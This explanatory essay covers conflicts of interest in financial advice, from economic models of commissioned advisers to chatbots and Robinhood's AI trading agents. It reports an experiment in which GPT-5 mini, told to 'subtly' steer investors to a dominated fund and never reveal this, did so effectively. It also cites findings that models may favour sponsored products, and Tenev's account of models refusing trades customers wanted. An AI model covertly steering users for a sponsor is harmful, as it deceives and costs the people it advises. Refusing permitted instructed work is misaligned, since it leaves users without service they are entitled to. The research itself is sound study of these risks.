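A chatbot can slant its advice to please the user, which is sycophancy, or to benefit whoever pays for the recommendation. Economists have long studied the second problem in human advisers, and a 2026 experiment extended this work to chatbots. In the experiment, a few lines of instruction were enough for a chatbot to lead many investors into a fund that was certain to leave them worse off. There is much less evidence on what commercial chatbots do.

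### Selling through a commissioned agent

A firm that sells people unsuitable products may face complaints, fines and a damaged reputation. In *Misselling through Agents*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) explain why it might still let its salespeople do so. A salesperson has to find customers and advise some of them not to buy. When she makes no sale, the firm can't tell whether she gave honest advice or never looked for a customer, so it can't reward the two jobs separately. The commission that gets her to look for customers also tempts her to sell to those who shouldn't buy.

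In their model, the salesperson earns a salary *w*, plus a commission *b* if she makes a sale. If the product turns out not to suit the customer and this comes to light, she loses both. Let *q* be the probability that the product suits the customer, given what she has learned, and let *d* be the chance that an unsuitable sale comes to light. She recommends the product when

(*w* + *b*) × (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) > *w*

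The left side is her average pay from a sale, and the right side is what she gets for advising against one. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which she will still sell:

*q* > 1 − *b* ÷ (*d*(*w* + *b*))

Suppose an adviser's salary is $100 and half of unsuitable sales are detected. With a commission of $25, she recommends the product to any client it has more than a 60% chance of suiting. A commission of $50 lowers that threshold to 33%, and at $100 she recommends it to everyone. Weaker detection also lowers the threshold. If only a quarter of unsuitable sales are detected, it falls to 20% with the $25 commission.

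The firm could raise the bar for suitability and still motivate the adviser to find customers, but only by increasing both the commission and the salary. The salary is expensive because she collects it even if she never looks for a customer. The firm therefore accepts a lower bar than it would otherwise choose. It expects to lose money on its least suitable sales but saves more than that in wages. Inderst and Ottaviani find that larger penalties and better detection raise the bar, and that it falls when customers are harder to find.

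A firm doesn't have to pay a chatbot commission to find customers. In the model, an owner who sells directly sets a higher minimum for *q*, the probability that the product suits the customer, than a firm that works through agents. Replacing salespeople with software could therefore reduce misselling, but it would not end it. If every customer costs the same to serve, an owner gains from a sale whenever the profit margin exceeds (1 − *q*) times the expected penalty for an unsuitable sale. With a margin of $50 and an expected penalty of $200, the minimum is 75%. If weak enforcement cuts the expected penalty to $60, the minimum drops to about 17%.

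Customers in this model cannot see the commission, but they correctly guess how low the firm's standards are and will pay less for the product as a result. Disclosing the commission partly deters the firm from lowering its standards, because customers will pay more when they see a weaker sales incentive. This protection depends on people discounting advice from someone with an interest in the sale, and the chatbot experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

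Advisers who sell other companies' products face pressure from outside their own firm. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models product providers that compete to influence an adviser with hidden kickbacks or disclosed commissions. A chatbot that compared funds from several companies would face the same pressure if those companies paid for recommendations.

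### Why a trusted manager caters to clients' beliefs

Nobody in the second model needs to push an unsuitable product, because the clients already want it. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, start from people who are too anxious to invest in risky assets on their own. A manager they trust reduces that anxiety, much as a familiar doctor reassures a patient, and they will pay for the reassurance even if the manager has no special skill. Most clients trust one manager more than another, so competition does not push fees down to cost. In the model, the yearly fee is

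*θ* ÷ (1 + *θ*) × *R* ÷ 2

Here *R* is the return above cash that clients expect, and *θ* measures how much their trust differs between managers. If they trust all managers equally, *θ* is 0 and so is the fee. When *θ* is at its maximum of 1, the fee is a quarter of *R*.

Because the fee depends on what clients expect, their mistakes can be profitable. Suppose clients believe that a technology fund will beat cash by 6 percentage points a year and a broad fund by 3, when the truth is the other way round. With *θ* at 1, the manager can charge 1.5% for the technology fund and 0.75% for the broad one. If the funds are equally volatile, clients also put twice as much money into the technology fund. It therefore earns the manager four times as much. More generally, revenue from a fund is proportional to

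(expected return)² ÷ variance

The manager could protect clients by selling only the right mix of the two funds, which in this example is one third technology. Doing so would cut revenue by 36% if the funds' returns are uncorrelated. The manager can pander without lying, by offering the fashionable fund and letting clients buy it. Gennaioli and colleagues add that a trusted adviser has a strong incentive to offer a wide range of products, because clients can then move their money between them and still pay the adviser's fees.

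The usual counterargument is that good results attract clients, so a manager should gain in the long run by steering people towards the better fund. Gennaioli and colleagues find that this holds when clients trust all managers equally. Competition has then already reduced today's fees to nothing, and a manager gives up no revenue by disappointing clients who want the fashionable fund. At the other extreme, clients never leave the manager they trust. If they are equally wrong about both funds, both managers pander when

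*δ* × *x*(1 + *x*) ÷ (1 + 2*x*) < (*H*² − *C*²) ÷ (2*H* × *M*)

*δ* is the weight the manager puts on future profit, and *x* is the variance of managers' skill divided by the variance of luck. *H* and *C* are the returns clients expect from the fashionable and unfashionable funds, and *M* is the sum of their two errors. In the example, *H* is 6, *C* is 3 and *M* is 6, so the right side is 0.375. If luck varies ten times as much as skill, the left side is at most about 0.09, and managers pander. If skill and luck vary equally, a manager who puts a weight above 0.56 on future profit does better by being honest. Over a few years, luck accounts for much of the difference between investment records, so the first case is probably more realistic.

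Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the model's starting point in a laboratory. Participants took substantially more risk with a manager who had proved more trustworthy in an earlier game, even if that manager charged more. This supports the idea that people pay for trust, but it is not evidence that managers exploit it. Trust can also help clients in the model, because someone who would otherwise keep all their money in the bank may be better off with an expensive manager than with none.

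Whether the prediction applies to a chatbot depends on how its provider makes money. A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same whichever fund the user buys. One that takes a percentage of the money invested, at a higher rate for fashionable products, has the same reason to pander as the managers in the model. Commercial pressure and training on user approval would then both push its chatbot toward pandering.

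### What human advisers recommend, and what they buy

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) describes a study in which trained auditors met financial advisers and presented them with different portfolios. Some portfolios chased recent returns, which suited the advisers' financial interests, while others went against those interests by holding shares of a single company or index funds with very low fees. The advisers often reinforced the mistakes that earned them money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees.

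The clients with index funds are the most relevant case for judging advisers' restraint. Their portfolios were already cheap and diversified, so they had little to gain from a change, yet advisers still urged them towards costlier funds. This is a nearly pure case of needless action, and it fits what both models predict when an adviser's pay depends on the product.

Pay may not be the main cause, though. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as their clients did. They traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive active funds. Advisers who recommended these funds only for the commission would have bought something cheaper for themselves.

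In a 2018 working paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues examined records from two firms, covering more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The funds in the advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% in their clients' portfolios. Both groups trailed passive benchmarks by about 3 percentage points a year after costs. The advisers earned commissions on their own purchases, but the gap between the two groups was still close to zero after accounting for them.

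Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept chasing returns and buying expensive funds after they left the industry and no longer had clients to impress. This suggests that they hadn't held bad funds just to sell them more convincingly. The advisers' habits also seem to have affected their clients. When an adviser died or retired and clients had to move to another, the clients' investments changed in ways that reflected the new adviser.

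These results do not rule out conflicts of interest in the industry. The advisers worked for only two firms, and some may have put commissions first. Linnainmaa and colleagues also note that a firm could profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds, although they doubt that this happened at the independent dealers they studied. Previtero, one of the three researchers, received financial support for the research from Canadian financial firms.

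The finding still weakens the case that commissions are the whole problem. If an adviser believes in frequent trading, banning his commission won't change what he recommends. Removing every sponsor likewise might not change the advice of a chatbot that has learned from stock tips in its training text, as Winder and colleagues suspect. With a chatbot, however, researchers can separate the effects of training and incentives directly by asking the same model the same question with and without an instruction to sell.

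### A chatbot with orders to favour one fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, made this comparison using a dominated product, which leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative whatever the market does. Buying it is therefore a mistake regardless of the buyer's attitude to risk. The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with a final sample of 3,700 participants, including those who played advisers or represented a bank.

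Each investor received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25p, in each of six periods. The investor first chose a fixed amount, between 15 and 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into an account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Only after fixing the amount did the investor see the two funds, which tracked the same index but charged differently:

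- Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value.
- Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value.

If *x* is the amount invested each period, *β* the charge on each purchase and *α* the percentage taken at the end, the final value of a fund is

(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × growth

Growth depends only on the index, so it is the same for both funds and cannot change which one is better. Fund A wins whenever

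*x* < (*β*_B(1 − *α*_B) − *β*_A(1 − *α*_A)) ÷ (*α*_A − *α*_B)

With these charges, the threshold is

(6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) ≈ 66.7

Fund A is therefore better for anyone who invests up to 66 units a period, and Fund B is better from 67 upwards.

Suppose an investor puts in all 100 units. Before growth, each contribution is worth 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units in Fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 in Fund B. If the index rises in all six periods, the investor ends with about 1,479 units in A or 1,512 in B. If it falls in all six, the totals are about 376 and 385. Fund B finishes 2.2% ahead in both cases and with any mix of rises and falls.

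The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It had both funds' charges and the amount the investor had committed. A random draw decided which fund it would promote. Its instructions were to steer investors "subtly" towards that fund if they asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never to mention the assignment. Greubel and colleagues had earlier asked the model to identify the better fund without telling it to promote either, and it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases. Bad advice therefore came from the instructions, not from an inability to identify the better fund.

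Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised this by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. In a second version, the chatbot was presented as a service of the investor's bank, and investors knew that a participant representing the bank would get a bonus that depended on their choice. In two other versions, human advisers had to promote one of the funds and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. The table gives the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

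| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the dominated fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest did not measurably protect investors. The two chatbot versions differed by less than 3 points in either direction, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the disclosure was weak, because investors learned only that a bonus depended on their choice, not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. A notice that the bank earned more from Fund B might have made them more suspicious of a recommendation to buy it. Some investors may also have followed the advice to help another participant get the bonus.

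The chatbot moved people further than members of the public did, by 9.9 points towards the better fund and 13.6 points towards the worse one. Its advantage over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional and, when the advice was bad, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why investors followed it

Investors most often sent the chatbot just one message, so it did not wear them down. It also made much the same arguments as the human advisers, mainly about charges. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for this rating reduced the gap in success from 12.2 to 2.2 points, but the gap was 6.3 points when the analysis also included measures of language. A model may favour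 its own style of writing, but ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

Investors knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person, which may have mattered too. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a professional and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. People seem to trust a chatbot's advice more after reading it than they expect to.

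HEC Paris describes experiments with a large German savings bank in which customers followed AI advice more closely when a human banker passed it on, so involving a person does not necessarily make clients more cautious. The bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse. But if a bank's software favoured the bank's own funds, a banker who passed on its recommendation without checking it could make customers more likely to follow it.

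Financial knowledge offered limited protection. Among investors who committed 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues note that these investors were somewhat more financially literate. Still, many may have chosen correctly without advice simply because Fund B, the better fund for them, had the lower management fee, the kind of charge that investors usually compare. About 72% of those who had committed less also chose Fund B without advice, although it was the wrong choice for them. Someone relying on a rule of thumb has little other basis for rejecting a chatbot's fluent argument against it.

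Investors had a faint sense that something was wrong. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the dominated one. A provider that tracked only satisfaction scores would see this small drop but miss that the chatbot had led nearly two thirds of the second group to the dominated fund.

Choosing the wrong fund cost the investor who put in 100 units a period only 2p to 8p. People may check advice more carefully when their retirement savings depend on it, though real charges are also harder to compare than two numbers on a screen. Investors in the experiment had already committed their money and were choosing where to put it, so the results show how a chatbot can raise a client's costs without causing needless trading.

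### From instructions to practice

GPT-5 mini promoted the dominated fund because the researchers instructed it to. Their results show that a chatbot can steer investors effectively, but not how often commercial services give chatbots such instructions. The same limit applies to research on sponsored recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study outside finance, found that persuasive chatbots led more people to select sponsored products and that explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. Greubel and colleagues also report that disclosure failed to help in their experiment.

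Ordinary safety training evidently does not stop a model from recommending a legal but inferior product. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when commercial incentives conflict with the user's interests. According to Greubel and colleagues' summary, those incentives could lead the models to favour more expensive sponsored products or to obscure the conflict of interest. GPT-5 mini's compliance in the fund experiment is consistent with this.

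Real services have shown parts of this pattern. Mezzi's rewritten instructions led to more buy recommendations, though there is no sign that anyone paid for them. Schwab's robo-adviser held clients' cash in a way that benefited Schwab. Neither case involved a chatbot persuading a client to buy a sponsored fund, but together they show that providers do adjust automated advice for their own reasons.

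Banks already have virtual assistants through which they could steer clients. Bank of America says that its assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, as Greubel and colleagues note. Erica uses predefined responses, not a large language model, so the bank can review every answer before a customer sees it. With a generative model, the bank writes the instructions but cannot read each answer in advance, and outsiders who see only the answers may not be able to tell that an instruction exists. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that openness about the use of AI is not enough and calls for such systems to be monitored and audited.

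Advertising introduces a commercial interest into general chatbots. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid versions. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. A labelled advertisement beside an independent answer is a much milder conflict than the one Greubel and colleagues created, where the sponsor's interest shaped the answer itself. The announcement came before the test, so it cannot show whether banks, brokers or fund companies later bought advertisements, and evidence that chatbots now carry investment advertising is lacking.

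Referral payments would be a stronger incentive to steer users than advertising. If card issuers paid OpenAI for each application that users completed through its planned ChatGPT feature, the company would earn a commission much like those in Inderst and Ottaviani's models, and would lose it whenever ChatGPT talked a user out of applying. That commission would reward selling a particular product, whereas a broker paid for each order gains from any trade the client makes.

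## Trading apps that earn from activity

A broker that charges no commission can still earn money each time a customer trades, so it has a reason to design an app that encourages trading. Experiments show that some common app features do increase trading. Robinhood has added AI agents to an app aimed at active traders. Its published figures do not show whether the agents make customers trade more, but its revenue would probably rise if they did.

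### How a free trade pays the broker

Robinhood charges no commission on shares, exchange-traded funds or options on shares. The Information's *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* (2026) explains that trading firms and exchanges pay Robinhood for sending them its customers' orders. This arrangement, called payment for order flow, works because the trading firms earn money from the spread.

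Suppose a trading firm buys 100 shares from one customer at $49.99 each and sells them to another at $50.01. It makes $2 and might pay the broker 30 cents for each order. Both customers pay through a slightly worse price rather than a visible charge. The broker gets 30 cents per order whether or not the trade was worth making.

Trading firms pay brokers more for orders they expect to earn more from, so shares with narrow spreads tend to bring the broker less. Options often have much wider spreads, and they are Robinhood's largest source of trading revenue. The 2026 figures below come from 钛媒体's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Most of the 2025 figures come from Robinhood itself.

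| Source of revenue | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | $304 million | $399 million |
| Event contracts | Under $29 million | $173 million |
| Shares | $86 million | $121 million |
| Cryptocurrency | $268 million | $120 million |
| All trading | $730 million | $867 million |
| Total revenue | $1.27 billion | $1.42 billion |

Trading produced 61% of Robinhood's revenue in the 2026 quarter, or about $30 for each of its roughly 29 million customers. Someone who bought an index fund years ago and left it alone contributed almost nothing to that trading revenue, so active customers must have brought in far more than $30 each.

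Event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if something happens, such as a team winning a match, already earn Robinhood more than shares do. They are a poor substitute for shares in a savings plan. Shareholders can expect to share in companies' profits over time, but event contracts only move money between traders, who as a group must lose money after costs.

Robinhood also earns interest, which made up 36% of its revenue in the 2025 quarter. Some of this comes from margin loans, which customers use to buy more securities than their own money would cover. A customer with $10,000 who borrows $5,000 at 5% pays the broker $250 a year. If her investments fall by 20%, she loses $3,000, or 30% of her own money. The broker earns this interest even if she never trades again, but it earns more if she borrows more to invest.

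Some of Robinhood's income comes from customers who rarely trade. The company had 4.8 million paying subscribers in mid-2026, and it charges a small percentage fee for its automated investing service. On the July 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Shiv Verma, listed customers' net deposits first among three measures of the company's success. But the automated service had only about 285,000 customers in late April, roughly 1% of the company's total. The first of Robinhood's three stated aims is to be the leading platform for active traders.

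Robinhood loses revenue when customers lose interest in a product, as happened with cryptocurrency. KSL's *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading* links the drop in the company's quarterly profit to slower cryptocurrency trading. Nothing suggests that customers were worse off for trading less cryptocurrency, but the company needed growth in options and event contracts to make up the lost revenue.

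### Features that prompt a trade

An engagement practice is an app design feature, such as a notification, a reward or a list of popular stocks, that prompts people to use the app more. In an experiment described in *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), the Ontario Securities Commission tested two of these practices on 2,430 Canadians, just over half of whom were investors. Participants received $10,000 in play money and could trade six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. The more their portfolio was worth at the end, the more real money they earned, up to $1.70.

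One group of participants got 100 points for every purchase or sale. Every 1,200 points were worth one cent, and nobody could earn more than about 8 cents this way. The group still made 39% more trades than a control group that used the same app without points.

Another group saw a weekly list of the three most heavily traded stocks. They did not trade more often, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% in the control group. Neither feature made portfolios measurably less diversified, although participants had only six stocks to choose from, which left little room for a difference.

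Trading was free in that experiment, so participants had little reason to hold back. In *Digital engagement practices*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on behalf of the FCA, in which trading cost money and could not be expected to improve returns. They gave each of 9,140 people in the UK 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in total, to divide among nine investments. Over the next five minutes, participants could trade for a 2% fee or earn a penny each time they correctly copied out a short code. All nine investments had the same average growth rate, and their prices moved unpredictably around it. The best plan was to invest everything at the start, never trade again and spend the five minutes copying codes.

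Few people can have followed this plan, because even the control group averaged 13.6 trades. A second group saw a pop-up message every 15 seconds, such as one announcing that a company had made gains and asking whether it was time to buy or sell. This group made 1.5 more trades than the control group, an increase of 11%. A third group had a 70% chance of winning points with each purchase, and the points improved their odds in a draw for £10. They made 1.6 more trades than the control group, an increase of 12%, although the draw was worth only about 0.1p to each person.

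Two other features, flashing red and green prices and a leaderboard of successful traders, did not significantly change the number of trades. All four features distracted people from the paid task, cutting the number of codes they copied by 8% to 25%.

None of the features significantly reduced investment returns, but the experiment was far too noisy to detect the likely loss. Each extra trade lowered a participant's return by about 0.1 percentage points, so 1.5 extra trades would lower it by about 0.15 points. Individual returns varied by luck, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. With about 1,800 people in each group, the difference between two groups' average returns has a standard error of nearly 1 point, over six times the likely loss.

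Features borrowed from games do not always increase trading. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* describes a later experiment with 3,509 Canadians, in which people who saw a leaderboard made 14% fewer trades than the control group. Participants who saw a social feed, or who could copy a successful trader, did not trade significantly more often, but they put 12% and 18% more of their trading, respectively, into the stocks that the feature promoted. In July 2026, Robinhood was preparing its own social feed. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that customers had until then mostly found trading ideas elsewhere, and that the feed would help them come up with more.

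These experiments were short, with pennies at stake, but evidence from real accounts is consistent with their results, at least for notifications. According to Gathergood and colleagues' summary, a 2022 study by Moss found that alerts about 5% price moves raised trading on Robinhood by 25% just after customers received them. A trade made soon after an alert could still be sensible, but a 5% price move alone rarely changes what a long-term saver should own.

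Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, in *Playing the market*, linked British investors' trading records to their credit files. Customers of apps with many engagement practices traded more often and had worse returns than customers of apps with few. Large losses were also 4.8 percentage points more common among them after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. The researchers warn against treating the link as cause and effect, because people who already want to speculate may choose apps with more of these practices.

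### From connected agents to Loops

In late May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside data and services. The agent traded from a separate account that the customer had funded, at first only in shares and soon in options as well. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these separate accounts by early July and more than 150,000 by late September, about one for every 190 customers. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, according to Roberts.

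Setting up a connection took some technical skill. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler version called Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its app. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account, chooses a model and describes a strategy in ordinary language. Roberts reported that all Robinhood customers would have access that week, but in the announcement Robinhood said only that the agents were coming soon to eligible US customers.

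The company also announced Loops, which turn a strategy into an instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly. A Loop could check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions are met, or look for opportunities overnight. Frequent checks give even a mostly restrained agent many chances to make a mistake. An agent that checks every trading morning and makes a needless trade on one day in 20 will make 12 or 13 of them a year.

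A customer could also use a Loop to limit trading, by telling the agent to follow a robo-adviser's rebalancing rule and otherwise do nothing. Robinhood's examples are about finding trades, though, and its announcement likewise promotes weekend trading with the line "The stock market never sleeps, and neither should your portfolio."

Robinhood customers can subscribe to Agent Apps, which give an agent extra data. Those with announced prices cost $5 to $30 a month after a free month. The most expensive looks for unusual options activity, and others track social-media chatter about shares, trades by members of Congress, weather forecasts and cryptocurrencies. All of these provide possible reasons to trade, and none of the apps Robinhood described is for rebalancing or reducing costs.

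Subscriptions can take a large share of a small account. The $30-a-month app costs $360 a year, which is 7.2% of a $5,000 account. The account's cost-to-equity ratio (a year's trading costs and fees divided by the average value of the account) is therefore at least 7.2%, and the account must earn at least that much to break even. A customer who has paid for trading signals may also feel that she should use them.

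Robinhood customers also pay for the text that the agent reads and writes, unless they choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which is free until the end of 2026. Robinhood executives told Roberts that most transactions would cost a negligible amount. If so, the charge will do little to discourage frequent checks.

### Thirty million uses a day

Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Using a tool is not the same as making a trade, although Roberts describes this activity as "transacting". An agent considering one purchase might use separate tools to look up the account balance, the current holdings, the share price and the company's earnings, then decide not to buy.

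The number of accounts also makes it very unlikely that these are all trades. Thirty million uses a day across 150,000 accounts is about 200 per account. Few people would let an agent place 200 orders a day, but a program that checks prices every few minutes could easily reach that number.

So far, customers' use of their agents looks more like experimentation. Abhishek Fatehpuria, who runs product management for Robinhood's brokerage, told The Information that some seemed to use their agents mainly for research. Others compared an agent's results with their own or set several agents against each other. Tenev said in July that customers usually put relatively little money into these accounts.

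### Models that do not want to trade

On the July earnings call, an analyst asked Tenev what the company was learning about customers who used agents, including how their investments had performed. He gave no performance figures, but said that outside agents were difficult to connect and that models were often unfamiliar with being used for trading. He said that "sometimes they'll fight you" and say they do not really want to trade, and that customers had to work hard to get what they wanted (Robinhood, 2026 transcript). He said the company was "hard at work" on both problems.

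Some of this reluctance is probably a fault. If a customer wants to sell half of a large holding in her employer's shares, a model that refuses because it tends to avoid trades prevents a worthwhile change. A customer who opens an account for automated trading can also reasonably expect the software to follow instructions.

But a model may also hesitate because the trade is a bad idea. A fix that removes all hesitation would make agents follow orders with less restraint. Tenev did not say how Robinhood planned to address the problem, or whether it would try to separate needless refusals from useful warnings. A broker that earns money from completed orders has a commercial reason to reduce both.

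### Access and control

Robinhood argues that its agents give ordinary people tools that only hedge funds, large banks and specialist trading firms used to have. It says its purpose is to widen ownership of investments, and Tenev says that ownership depends on markets, which depend on traders.

Wider access is valuable to someone who could not otherwise analyse her portfolio or understand a company's accounts, but it is a weaker argument for frequent trading. By Sharpe's arithmetic, active investors as a group cannot beat the market, and giving them all better data does not change that. If thousands of customers buy and act on the same $10 signal, much of any advantage it once gave will probably disappear.

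The case for control is stronger. An agent can spend only the money in its dedicated account, so a customer who puts in $500 cannot lose her retirement savings through it. She can set limits on its trades and turn off a Loop at any time. By default, she must approve each order, which gives her a chance to catch a mistake.

A Robinhood customer can turn off trade approvals and let an AI agent trade alone. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that the customer bears the loss from a bad trade even with approvals off. Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent does not amount to giving advice.

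Requiring customers to approve each trade may reduce trading less than it seems to. Each request alerts the customer to a possible trade and lets her make it at once. In that respect it resembles the pop-up messages in the FCA experiment, but it is more persuasive because it proposes a particular order that fits her strategy. Clients of the Indian portfolio tool also had to approve their trades, and their trading fees still rose after they first used it. Neither study tested an AI agent, so many Robinhood customers may still read the requests carefully and reject the poor ones.

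The dedicated account limits how much a customer can lose, but not how often the agent trades with the money in it. An agent could turn over a $500 account every week without breaking any of these limits, as long as each order stayed within the size the customer allowed.

### Whether agents raise trading

Robinhood could gain from agents even if it earned less on each of their orders. The Information notes that trading firms might pay Robinhood less for orders from agents that react quickly to news, because such orders are harder to profit from. They might pay more if agents' strategies are easy to predict. Suppose Robinhood earns 30 cents on an ordinary order and only 15 cents on an agent's. If a customer went from placing ten orders a month herself to having an agent place 40, Robinhood's revenue from her would rise from $3 to $6. When customers connect their own agents, Robinhood also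 doesn't pay to run the models.

Robinhood executives already accept a similar trade-off with people. They have said that the company focuses on attracting active traders and gaining market share rather than earning as much as possible from each trade.

It is still unclear whether agents increase trading. Tenev said in July that trading volumes in agent accounts were growing, but volumes would grow as more customers opened these accounts, even if nobody traded more than before. The figures for accounts and tool use do not show whether trading has increased either. A customer might move trades she would have made anyway from her main account to the agent's, or use an agent's research to decide against a purchase.

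Comparing customers with and without agents would probably exaggerate the effect, since the first people to connect one are likely to be keen traders already. A fairer test would track each customer's turnover across all their accounts before and after they got access, and compare it with that of similar customers who had to wait. Baldinger used similar differences in timing to study Mezzi's users. Robinhood has the records for such a study, and could run a more reliable one by giving access to randomly chosen customers first.

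## When the model places the trades

Robinhood's figures don't show how often its agents trade, but researchers and other platforms have recorded agents' decisions in far more detail. Most agents do nothing at any single check, but they check so often that they can still trade a lot. Most end up with less money than an investor who buys once and holds. Nearly all of these agents had instructions to trade for profit, so the records are weak evidence of how a model would manage a pension for someone who wanted it left alone.

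### From market data to an order

A trading agent is a loop built around a language model. A program collects prices and account details and sends them to the model in a prompt. The model replies with an action in a fixed format, which the program turns into an order. Minutes or hours later, the program repeats the process with new prices.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one such loop. In October 2025 Nof1, a start-up, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a public contest called Alpha Arena, with the sole goal of maximizing profit. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price, never expire and let a trader take a position several times larger than the money put down. Every two or three minutes, the program sent each model recent prices, technical indicators and a list of its open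 positions. The model could buy, sell short, hold or close. For each new trade, it also had to give the prices at which to take the profit or cut the loss.

On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per coin, with a profit target of $111,000. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program prompted the model for a decision 443 times, and the model kept the position every time. The position closed automatically when the price reached the target.

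Nof1 picked this example, but it shows that prompting a model in a loop does not always make it trade needlessly. The exit plan probably helped, since the program repeated it in every prompt. Still, the position stayed open only because the model gave the same answer 443 times in a row. The model held back from trading, but it was not cautious. The position was worth about $67,000 in an account of $10,259, so without the stop, a 15% fall in bitcoin would have wiped out nearly the whole account.

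### Why the loop can breed trades

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) attributes unstable trading to the way these loops use a model. The model has no memory between calls, so it evaluates the market afresh each time, and the positions it opened earlier appear only as text in the prompt.

Small changes in the input can also flip the model's decision. Prices and indicators move smoothly, but the model has to choose between buying, holding and selling. Suppose it tends to buy when an indicator is above 50 and sell when it is below. Readings of 51, 49, 52 and 48 then produce four trades, although the indicator has barely moved. A rule that bought above 55 and sold below 45 would produce none. A robo-adviser's rebalancing band prevents trades on small movements in the same way, but a model has no such band unless someone adds one.

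Finally, the model faces no penalty for a needless trade, even though the trade costs the account money. It picks whichever action looks most reasonable in the current market. A developer can mention fees in the prompt, as Nof1 did, but that doesn't ensure that the model compares them with the expected gain. Zhang and colleagues argue that models in this position tend to trade either too much or not at all.

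To measure the instability, the researchers had six models trade bitcoin once a day through 2025, moving the whole account in or out each time. Each model did this five times under identical settings, with the deliberate randomness in its replies switched off. Two runs of GPT-5.2 chose the same action on about 88% of days. Two runs of Gemini 3 Pro matched on only 36% to 48% of days, depending on the pair compared. Even GPT-5.2's five runs had returns ranging from a gain of roughly 5% to a loss of roughly 20%.

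This is better evidence of inconsistency than of overtrading. Two runs can differ in when they trade even if both trade rarely, and most of the models chose to hold on at least three-quarters of days. The exception was Grok 4.1 Fast, which chose to buy or sell on about 40% of days. Trading was also free in this test. But Zhang and colleagues report that models often reversed a trade soon after making it, and that telling them to wait for a minimum period reduced these reversals but did not eliminate them.

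As with Robinhood's Loops, even a low error rate adds up over many checks. An agent that checks a cryptocurrency market every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If it wrongly decides to trade 1% of the time, it makes almost three needless trades a day, or more than a thousand a year.

### Two fleets of agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest record of agents working for real users. The researchers work for DXRG, which built and runs both platforms they studied. Their findings are easier to believe because they are mostly unflattering to those platforms, but outsiders cannot check the raw records.

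On the first platform, DX Terminal Pro, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, called vaults, for 21 days in February and March 2026. A Qwen model from Alibaba managed each vault, trading 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that exist mainly as jokes or fads). The platform called the model 7.5 million times, which led to about 300,000 actions, so the model did nothing on about 96% of calls. Each vault still averaged roughly 86 actions, or four a day.

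The median vault ended with about half its starting value, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Owners as a whole withdrew 92% of the money they deposited, so the larger vaults probably did much better than the median.

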